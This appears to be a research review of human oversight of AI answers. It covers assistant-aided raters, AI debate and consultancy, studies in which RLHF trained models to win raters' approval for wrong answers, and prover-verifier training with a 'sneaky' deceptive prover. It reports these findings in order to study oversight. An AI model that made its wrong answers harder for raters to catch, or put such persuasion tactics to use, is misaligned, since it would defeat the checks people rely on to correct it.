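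Five people worked on each set and were paid at least $20 an hour, whether or not their answers were right. They could ask the assistant, a chat model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF, any question, but they could not search the web. The assistant was given the QuALITY story but not the question, unless the participant typed it in. Participants could also reset the conversation, which erased the assistant's memory of it, and ask again to see whether the answer changed. Everyone answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have favoured the unaided condition.

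Bowman and colleagues left one person from each group out of their published results. Without the assistant, one participant scored 84% on MMLU and another 89% on QuALITY, far above the rest. The researchers believe the two were exceptionally good at trivia and speed-reading, though they couldn't fully rule out cheating.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
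| Assistant, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimate for experts (MMLU) or unhurried readers (QuALITY) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant did best on its own when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version its reward model scored highest. People with the assistant beat that by about 10 points on both sets. The lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain because people were tested on only 100 questions, while the assistant's own scores come from the full question sets. With 100 questions, the selection of questions could move a score by about 4 points.

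On QuALITY, the assistant mostly saved reading time. Participants asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for that quotation. Even when the assistant only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive name or object that they could search for. It helped less with questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things.

MMLU questions came with no text to search, so participants checked whether the assistant's answers were consistent with each other. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the assistant between questions. Participants learned to trust it on simple facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

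### Confidence with and without the assistant

The assistant made people much more confident. On QuALITY, average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their 76.8% accuracy with the assistant. On MMLU, confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

Bowman and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across five levels of confidence. With the assistant, the error fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU. One likely reason is that people could check the assistant's answers against the story on QuALITY, but only against what they already knew on MMLU.

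Even very high confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy on MMLU. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, weighted by confidence, the combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions. It was right on 81% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%. On QuALITY, the combined answer reached the maximum on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them.

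### Marked answers and missing participants

Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked and how far to trust it. Someone who supervises a model that knows more than they do gets no such feedback. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, which suggests that people learned little from the feedback after the early questions. They could still have learned a lot from the first few dozen. It is therefore unclear whether people would recognise a good method, or know when to stop trusting a bad one, without seeing the correct answers.

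Sandwiching needs people who are worse at the task than the model, so it makes sense to exclude the two strongest participants. But this also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. If the assistant had made no difference to these two, the average gains would have been about 15 points on MMLU and 23 on QuALITY, instead of 18 and 28. The exclusions probably exaggerate the benefit, but they can't account for most of it.

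### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and proposed a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Resetting the conversation, which participants had recommended, was also associated with lower accuracy. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference.

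This pattern would appear if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest, without gaining much from questioning it. It doesn't prove that they did, because people probably ask more when a question is hard for both them and the assistant, and they might have done even worse without the extra messages.

A rough calculation shows that simple deference could have been enough. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of questions and takes the assistant's answer on the others, where it is right with probability *m*. Then:

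accuracy = k + (1 − k)m

The participants' unaided MMLU score, corrected for guessing, was 43%. Using that for *k* and the assistant's 57.2% for *m* gives 75.6%. Their actual score with the assistant was 75.4%.

The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people can tell which questions they know the answers to, and that the assistant is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the rest. If it was less accurate on those, deference alone would have produced a score below 75.4%, and good questioning must have made up the difference. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, almost 5 points below the actual score. That gap could be due to checking quotations or to chance.

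If people do combine their knowledge with the assistant's in this way, their lead over the assistant alone is

k + (1 − k)m − m = k(1 − m)

With *k* at 43%, the lead is 18 points over an assistant that is right 57% of the time, 4 points over one that is right 90% of the time, and about 1 point over one that is right 97% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the model is as likely to be wrong on questions people know the answer to as on questions they don't. Once a model has learned everything its raters know, the lead is zero, however many mistakes it makes on other questions.

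People's scores would keep rising as the assistant improved. On four-option questions, their gain over working alone is (1 − k)(m − 0.25), which grows with *m*. A study could therefore find that better assistants help people more, even as people add less to what the assistant could do without them. That contribution is what matters to a company that wants its raters to catch a model's mistakes, because a rater who defers on every question they can't answer will approve every wrong answer to those questions.

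### When people have little to add

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with people who knew very little about the questions. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question, had no web access, and knew that the assistant was usually but not always right. The instructions included the questioning methods that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended.

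When asked directly, the assistant answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' scores rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, which was still significantly below the 75% they would have got by adopting the assistant's direct answers. The assistant supplied knowledge that participants lacked, but they knew too little to improve on its answers.

The deference formula predicts about 77% here, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the result. In the published counts, the assistant's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, one per person, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. Their final answers therefore matched about 62% of the assistant's wrong answers. The overall score implies that they also matched about 82% of its right ones. They corrected 72 mistakes but rejected roughly 100 correct answers.

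Still, T − F was about 20 points, so the verdicts contained some information about which answers were right, even though they were less accurate than blind trust.

Some of that information came from the assistant changing its answer. In 20 of the 72 cases, the assistant supported the right option during the conversation. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. These methods work on a model that contradicts itself when it is wrong, but not on one that makes consistent mistakes or deceives competently.

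Besides what people knew, the two experiments differed in practice and feedback, which could explain part of the contrast. Recchia and colleagues' participants answered four questions instead of 200 and weren't told as they went whether their answers were right. But the result fits Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. The review found that when the AI system was better than the people, people and the system together usually did worse than the system alone. When the people were better, the two together usually did better than either alone.

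### Opposing arguments and critiques

Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants also read an AI-written argument for each option before the conversation. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and the planned tests found no significant benefit. A further analysis found that the arguments helped when the assistant's direct answer was wrong, with no sign of a matching loss when it was right. This is promising, because raters most need help with wrong answers. But the analysis was unplanned and rests on one question per person.

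An argument for the other option is partly a critique, since it gives the rater a reason to doubt the assistant's answer. A critique in the narrower sense lists faults in an answer without defending another. It could save time by pointing the rater to the line that matters, or supply knowledge by explaining why that line is wrong. The rater may be able to confirm quickly that the line matters, but has to take much of the explanation on trust.

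A study of whether an aid like this helps needs to include bad advice as well as good. *EduPanel* (2026) describes such a design for AI feedback on teaching videos. Twelve experts rated the videos alone, then again with AI scores on the screen. The researchers had replaced 26 of the scores with ones at least two points off, and told the experts only that the assistant could be wrong. Comparing responses to these planted errors with responses to 80 sound scores shows whether people notice bad advice or become more suspicious in general. Because the experts could check every score against the video, the design tests whether they pay attention more than whether they lack knowledge.

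### Debate about a story the rater can't read

Researchers usually compare debate, in which each side can criticise the other, with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the rater decides whether to accept it. The adviser argues for a wrong answer half the time, so a rater who always accepts the advice scores 50%. Consultancy is therefore a harsher test for raters than using an ordinary chat assistant, which is designed to give correct answers.

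Parrish and colleagues ran debates on QuALITY with limits of 90 seconds and five minutes, and found no benefit from written arguments when raters could also open the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let raters read the story. Raters saw two options, the advisers' arguments, and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. They could ask questions and decide when to stop. The 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debating team, served as both advisers and raters.

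With human advisers, raters were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the rater 40% of the time. The most common problem in the failed consultancies was that the rater never got the key evidence out of the consultant, whereas an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to quote it.

The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy months after the debates had begun and the mix of participants changed. With GPT-4 as the adviser, debate had no advantage. Raters were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and raters recognized that they were wrong 87% of the time. It was also poor at criticism, and raters gave it 1.6 out of 5 for how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments, compared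 with 2.5 for people.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI advisers. They used a newer version of GPT-4, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that a model judged most persuasive. They selected 21 of 30 raters for agreeing with each other and explaining their verdicts well. These raters scored 60% from the question alone, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Letting raters question the debaters made no difference.

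Raters' confidence helped indicate whether their verdicts were right here. In debates without questions, raters were at least 75% sure of about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

In both studies, raters used the aid instead of reading. A typical session in Michael and colleagues' experiment ran to about 1,000 words, far less than the story. Human advisers had to do that reading themselves, so only AI advisers save the time altogether.

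These results don't contradict Parrish and colleagues, whose raters had quotations from both sides and access to the story even without debate. Raters who hear from only one adviser and can't open the story have much more to gain from a second adviser. Neither of the later studies gave human raters both sides' quotations without the arguments, so the quotations may account for much of the benefit of debate.

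A third experiment with unread stories went much worse. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one of six AI models, so typical tricks may have less effect.

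Raters were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because there were only four stories and the true side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The stories in which it spoke second may have been harder. In both cases, accuracy was far below that in the QuALITY debates. In every debate, the wrong side accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had blamed most, so it probably had plenty of material for its argument.

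### Debate about facts the rater doesn't know

Debate helps less when the rater lacks knowledge than when the rater lacks access to a text. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge contested factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The advisers, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, could cite scientific sources, and each session took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

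Most of the difference between the two methods came from the mainstream group, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56% with a consultant but rose from 64% to 71% with a debate. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the two wasn't significant.

We can calculate from the published results that people ended up agreeing with about 84% of correct consultants and 63% of incorrect ones, a T − F of about 21 points. That is almost the same as in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, even though one adviser was wrong on purpose and the other by mistake. In both experiments, people accepted most of what a single adviser told them about subjects they couldn't check.

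In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The advisers had no source text to quote. Each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51% to 49%.

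Debate probably helped, but by less than the 16-point rise suggests. The percentages correspond to 92 people, who happened to start well below 50%. If they were mostly guessing, guessing again would have moved their score back towards 50% without any debate. Their final score of 57.6% isn't clearly above chance for a group of that size. Better evidence comes from another 127 people, whose accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read a debate and before they discussed it in groups. However, this rise wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

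### Why missing text is easier to replace

The table compares the assistants and debates after correction for guessing.

| Study and aid | What the rater lacked | Without the aid | With the aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowman and colleagues, chat on QuALITY | Reading time | 31% | 69% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | The text | About 0% | 68% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debate | The text | 20% | 76% |
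| Bowman and colleagues, chat on MMLU | Knowledge | 43% | 67% |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | Knowledge | 10% | 42% |
| Rahman and colleagues, AI debate | Knowledge | 26% | 40% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI debate | Knowledge | −17% | 15% |

Raters who lacked only the text did well in all three of these experiments, but not in Liu and colleagues' detective debates. Raters who lacked knowledge did well only on MMLU, where they already knew a good deal.

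A plausible reason is that anyone can understand a genuine quotation from a story and see which answer it supports. A quotation from a surgery textbook may be just as genuine, but the rater still has to know whether it applies to the case. The comparison is loose, though, because Michael and colleagues' raters were mostly practised debaters and Khan and colleagues had selected theirs, while each of Carro and colleagues' raters judged a single debate. The knowledge questions may also have been harder.

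Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations directly, though with an AI model as the rater. The model's accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could only quote, because arguing gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead.

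## Answers trained to win approval from time-limited raters

The debaters and consultants who defended wrong answers did so because researchers assigned them that side. A model trained with RLHF isn't told to defend wrong answers, but a wrong answer that raters approve earns as much reward as a correct one. Training can therefore replace mistakes that raters notice with mistakes they miss. If it does, a false approval rate measured before training will be lower than the rate after training, even for the same raters with the same time and tools.

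### How selection raises the false approval rate

Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong. Half of the wrong answers contain an obvious error, and raters approve 10% of these. The other half contain a subtle error, and raters approve 70% of them. The false approval rate, F, is 40%.

A company now keeps only the approved answers and trains the model to produce the same mix of answers. Seven in eight of the wrong answers that raters approved have a subtle error, so the new F is 62.5%, although no rater has become worse at judging answers.

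In general, if *f* is the chance that raters approve a particular wrong answer, this selection weights each wrong answer by its *f*. The new average is the mean of f² divided by the mean of f, which works out as

new F = F + Var(f) / F

where Var(f) is the variance of *f* across the wrong answers. F rises whenever some wrong answers are harder to catch than others.

The approval rate on correct answers, T, also rises, but it often has less room to do so. If raters approve half of the correct answers 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, T goes from 80% to about 81%. The difference T − F drops from 40 points to 19.

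In this example, the model becomes more accurate even as its answers become harder to check. Two thirds of its answers are now correct, up from half, because raters approved correct answers twice as often as wrong ones. But approval accuracy falls slightly, from 70% to 67%.

Real training can select much more strongly than this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes two ways to control the strength. One is a setting for how far training moves the model towards high-reward answers. The other is how many answers a developer generates before keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

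The example also assumes that the model can give more correct answers. If a question is too hard for the model, or the model lacks the necessary information, it can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

### The same raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had raters judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF, without telling them which version wrote each answer. The study used 250 questions for each of two tasks.

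The reading task used QuALITY questions, each reduced to the right option and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and argued for it. The raters were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had the story and three minutes per question.

For the programming task, the model wrote solutions to problems from a collection called APPS. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the official tests for its problem, an average of 34.

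Wen and colleagues hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, and used a practice round to remove people who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. Both groups were therefore probably better than typical raters.

None of the training rewards came directly from the main experiment's verdicts. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained a task-specific one on verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate study, whose raters had no time limit. They trained a general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

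For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate the judgment of raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The imitation was fairly good, since the reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

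| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

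Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. Roughly 100 questions per column remain, which makes the exact size of each increase uncertain, but luck alone would rarely produce increases of 18 to 24 points.

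The 58.5% error rate is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If about half of the answers were correct, T − F is twice the approval accuracy minus 100 points. On that assumption, T − F fell from 18 points to 4 with the general reward model, and from 14 to −17 with the task-specific one. When T − F is negative, further training on the raters' verdicts would reward the model for being wrong.

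The raters also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. The programmers more often chose 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were. The programmers' pay discouraged them from choosing 50%, so these figures aren't true probabilities.

### Effort, time and skill

Wen and colleagues found no sign that raters did worse because they tried less hard on the trained model's answers. Readers used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after the model's training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

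The increase in errors doesn't seem to come from a few gullible raters either. It was statistically significant across raters in all three cases, but only barely for programming (p = 0.049), which had ten raters.

Unlike many raters in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, Wen and colleagues' readers didn't stop well before the time limit, which suggests they could have used more time. But Wen and colleagues gave everyone on a task the same limit and didn't compare groups with different levels of skill, so their study can't show whether longer limits or domain experts would have prevented the effect.

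Comparing the two tasks doesn't help much in separating the effects of expertise, time and tools. The programmers had a lower false approval rate than the readers both before and after the model was trained, but they also had more time, relevant training, a way to run code and a different kind of answer to judge.

The programming result is a reason to be cautious about tools. Training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and raters also tended to write simple tests. After such training, a passed test is weaker evidence of correctness, because the training has selected for passing. A checking tool may therefore help raters less than it did with an untrained model's answers if the training reward relies on the same kind of check.

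A further comparison suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the rise in false approvals. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness and had raters judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions, chosen at random. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, raters often said they were unsure, because this training had not improved the model's arguments.

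### Whether the training was realistic

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that faults in the training set-up caused much of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the original study reveals little about how often ordinary RLHF does so.

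Both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. They could not check the argument against the story, so they could only reward how plausible it sounded.

During training, the model received only the beginning of each story because the code cut the text to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the questions could still be answered from the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of them as unanswerable. When they repeated the original training with the general reward model, the resulting models each favored one option, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

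They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it went from about 52% to 50%. When they put the shortened stories back and kept the other changes, correctness stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the gain.

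Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues consider the reward models' missing information a deliberate part of the design, since real raters can't check a long text either. This is partly fair, because a person with three minutes can't read a whole story, but they can search it for a quotation, as the raters in this study could. Khan and colleagues' raters couldn't open the story, but they had verified quotations. The reward models were given neither the story nor verified quotations, so their judgments rested on less evidence than those of the people they were meant to imitate.

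Wen and colleagues' finding that correctness improved when they rewarded it directly counts slightly against the critique. If they used the same shortened stories for that training, which seems likely, the model could learn to be right more often despite the missing text. It might have used clues in the questions and answer options, as the model that Pang and colleagues tested without the stories must have done.

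These objections apply less to the programming result. But the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which could have affected what the model learned. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that training, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

More importantly, they didn't repeat the human part of the study. Their corrected model gives more right answers, but nobody knows how often raters would approve its wrong ones. The false approval rate can rise even when correctness also rises, as the example with obvious and subtle errors shows.

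The critique also leaves the measurement of the raters largely intact. The same people, with the same time and tools, approved far more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another. A false approval rate measured on one model therefore can't safely be assumed for another, however the other was produced. It is still uncertain how much ordinary RLHF raises that rate.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. RLHF increased the share of responses with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%, while four kinds of misleading language became more common. But because the study counted misleading language, it doesn't show how many wrong answers a careful rater would have approved.

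### Training for answers that people can check

Rewarding correctness alone can instead make answers hard to understand. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

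For OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 verdicts from 75 raters, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions were correct. Raters made nearly twice as many errors on solutions the model wrote after heavy training as on those it wrote before.

Part of that increase may come from the scoring. The instructions were to judge the whole solution, but the study counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. A rater who rejected a garbled solution that ended in the right number would have been marked wrong, perhaps unfairly.

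To keep solutions easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a limited human rater. Training alternated between two steps:

- The verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct.
- The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong ones that did.

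Each new round added the latest solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again.

Over several rounds, raters became faster and more accurate on the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the original model, although the prover had become much better at mathematics. However, the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained for correctness alone.

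The two roles were one difference between this training and ordinary RLHF. When Kirchner and colleagues dropped them and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, raters' accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

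In the same pilot, raters got worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. The method therefore made the model's helpful solutions easier to check, but it also made the model better at deceiving people when told to.

It is unclear whether the method would be useful for harder questions. It needs problems with known answers, which are scarce where even experts are unsure. The raters could also presumably have solved most of these problems themselves with enough time, so the experiment is about saving time and doesn't test whether a clearer solution can make up for missing knowledge.

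Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver works out the problem, and a translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, while keeping the same final answer. On school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model that they trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues' was right 22.3% of the time.

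Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They noticed that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but 43% still had the wrong answer. How the translations affect raters depends largely on whether tidying a wrong solution exposes the mistake or hides it.

Clearer presentation can raise approval of both correct and wrong answers. *HoT* (2025) used prompts, with no extra training, to make models highlight the key facts in their answers. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge each answer, and each student saw answers either with or without highlights. Highlights cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47 and raised approval of correct answers from 79% to 84%. But they also raised approval of wrong answers from 28% to 45%, so the gap between the two rates (T − F) fell from 51 points to 39.

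A format that lets people examine each step may work better. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who explored a model's reasoning as an interactive graph found the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who read ordinary written reasoning. They were also better at judging whether the reasoning was correct. Neither study trained a model to win approval in its new format, and the graph's advantage might shrink if developers trained a model that way.

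## How expertise, time, tools and number of raters combine

A domain expert with an hour and a search engine differs from a hurried crowdworker in expertise, time and tools at once. A company can also pay several people to judge the same answer. An equation helps to distinguish these four conditions.

### One equation for several conditions

Let P be the chance that a rater's judgement is correct, E the rater's expertise, *t* the time spent, K the tools (1 if the rater has a particular tool, 0 if not) and D the difficulty of the question. A simple model is:

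ln(P / (1 − P)) = b0 + b1·E + b2·ln t + b3·K − b4·D + b5·E·ln t + b6·E·K + b7·K·ln t + similar products with D

The left side is the log-odds of a correct judgement. It is 0 when P is 50%, and adding 1 to it raises P from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. Because the model uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of *t* adds the same amount to the log-odds.

The products are interactions, so the effect of one condition depends on another. Suppose b2 is 0, b5 is 0.5, and E is 1 for an expert and 0 for a novice. Going from 30 minutes to an hour then raises an expert's accuracy from 60% to 68% but doesn't change a novice's. The extra half hour could just as well help only the novice, who may need it to look up an answer that the expert recognises at once.

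Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014), in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, fitted a model of this kind, but without tools as a factor, to test results from 1,020 people in Germany. In the problem-solving examples they plotted, the coefficient of log time ranged from −0.62 for a strong solver on an easy task to 1.69 for a weak solver on a hard one. If the logarithm is natural, a coefficient of 1.69 means the odds of success roughly triple when time doubles. More time was therefore associated with success mainly when skill was low and the task was hard.

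But these people chose how long to spend. A strong solver who takes a long time over an easy task is probably stuck, and hurrying them wouldn't help. In one task, people had to pick suitable websites from a page of search results. Total time didn't predict success, but people who spent longer on the relevant websites did better, and people who spent longer on the results page did worse.

Studies of people judging AI content have the same problem. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people correctly judged whether content was true 67.3% of the time when they answered within 34 seconds and 74.1% when they took longer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people's accuracy before they saw the AI's suggestion stayed between 63% and 67% whether they took under two seconds or over twenty.

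The logarithm is also used only for convenience, and it fits the QuALITY results badly. A line through 48.2% at 45 seconds and 93.5% at about 55 minutes predicts 76% at five minutes, but Bowman and colleagues' unaided readers scored 48.6%. The equation is more useful for working out which effects a study can separate than for predicting scores.

### The studies side by side

The last column below gives accuracy corrected for guessing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For approve-or-reject tasks, chance is 50% accuracy.

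| Study | Raters | Time | Tools | Task and options | Corrected accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pang and colleagues | Screened crowdworkers | 45 seconds | Story | Answer, 4 | 0.31 |
| Pang and colleagues | Same pool | No limit, about 3 minutes each | Story, read in full | Answer, 4 | 0.88 |
| Parrish and colleagues | Screened crowdworkers | 90 seconds | Story | Answer, 2 | 0.36 |
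| Parrish and colleagues | Same pool | 90 seconds | Story, quotations | Answer, 2 | 0.47 |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Non-experts | 5 minutes | Story | Answer, 4 | 0.31 |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Same people | 5 minutes | Story, AI assistant | Answer, 4 | 0.69 |
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Non-experts | No limit | None | Answer, 4 | 0.43 |
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Same people | No limit | AI assistant | Answer, 4 | 0.67 |
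| GPQA | Skilled non-experts | Over 35 minutes | Web search | Answer, 4 | 0.12 |
| GPQA | Domain experts | About 15 minutes | No AI advice | Answer, 4 | 0.53 |
| Recchia and colleagues | Mostly non-experts | About 20 minutes | AI answer, research guidance, web search | Answer, 2 | 0.46 |
| Recchia and colleagues | Mostly non-experts | About 20 minutes | AI answer, web search | Answer, 2 | 0.48 |
| Irons and colleagues | Non-experts | 46 seconds | Full article | Approve or reject | 0.71 |
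| Wen and colleagues, before RLHF | Computing students | 10 minutes | Running code | Approve or reject | 0.37 |

The table lacks many combinations. Domain experts appear in only one row, and they had neither a one-minute limit nor an AI assistant. All of GPQA's non-experts had web access. No row covers people who had ten or twenty minutes with a story, and only one row involves running code.

Comparing rows from different studies can give absurd results. GPQA's non-experts and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers mostly lacked training in the questions' fields, and all could search the web. The GPQA non-experts spent at least 15 minutes longer per question but scored 0.12, while both groups of freelancers scored above 0.45. The extra time surely didn't lower the non-experts' score. The freelancers had seen an AI answer that was usually right, and GPQA's questions are probably much harder,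 because their writers tried to make them hard to answer even with a search engine.

Each set of questions has its own difficulty, D, in the equation. The difference between two rows from different sets therefore always includes an unknown difference in difficulty, which no correction for guessing removes. When two groups answer the same questions, D is the same for both and its main effect cancels out. The groups may still differ in several other conditions at once, as in the translation study, where the better-qualified raters also took longer.

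The task also affects scores. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) had 195 people either solve problems or grade solutions. Solving took longest, and people were least accurate when they graded a correct answer supported by flawed reasoning. The same person could therefore get very different scores in an answering row and an approving row. Scores also depend on the share of answers that are correct. Irons and colleagues' 0.71 would have been 0.65 if half of the answers had been correct instead of 70%.

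### Experiments that vary two conditions

The clearest evidence of an interaction comes from *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*. Participants first answered clinical questions with three options, without help or a time limit. They then answered again using a search engine for medical literature, under high, medium or low time pressure. The pressure came from an enforced limit on searching, according to the research protocol, *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*.

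| Time pressure while searching | Correct before search | Correct after search | Rise in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% | 0.45 |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% | 0.80 |
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% | 1.18 |

Search helped more than twice as much under low pressure as under high pressure, consistent with a positive b7. No group answered under a time limit without searching, so the experiment can't completely separate the effects of time to search and time to think. But people with unlimited time and nothing to consult scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, so thinking longer would probably have helped little.

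Better evidence can also make time matter less. Parrish and colleagues ran a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Longer limits helped only a little, and the benefit was largest for raters who had only the story. The other raters also had quotations, which probably reduced their need for extra time.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied both time pressure and the timing of AI advice. They had 316 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Under time pressure, people followed wrong advice more often when they saw it before making their own decision than in the other conditions. This difference didn't appear without time pressure.

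In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off between five-minute blocks. People who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the timer was switched off. If raters respond the same way, a company that relaxes its time limits may see little improvement at first, even if longer limits would help new raters.

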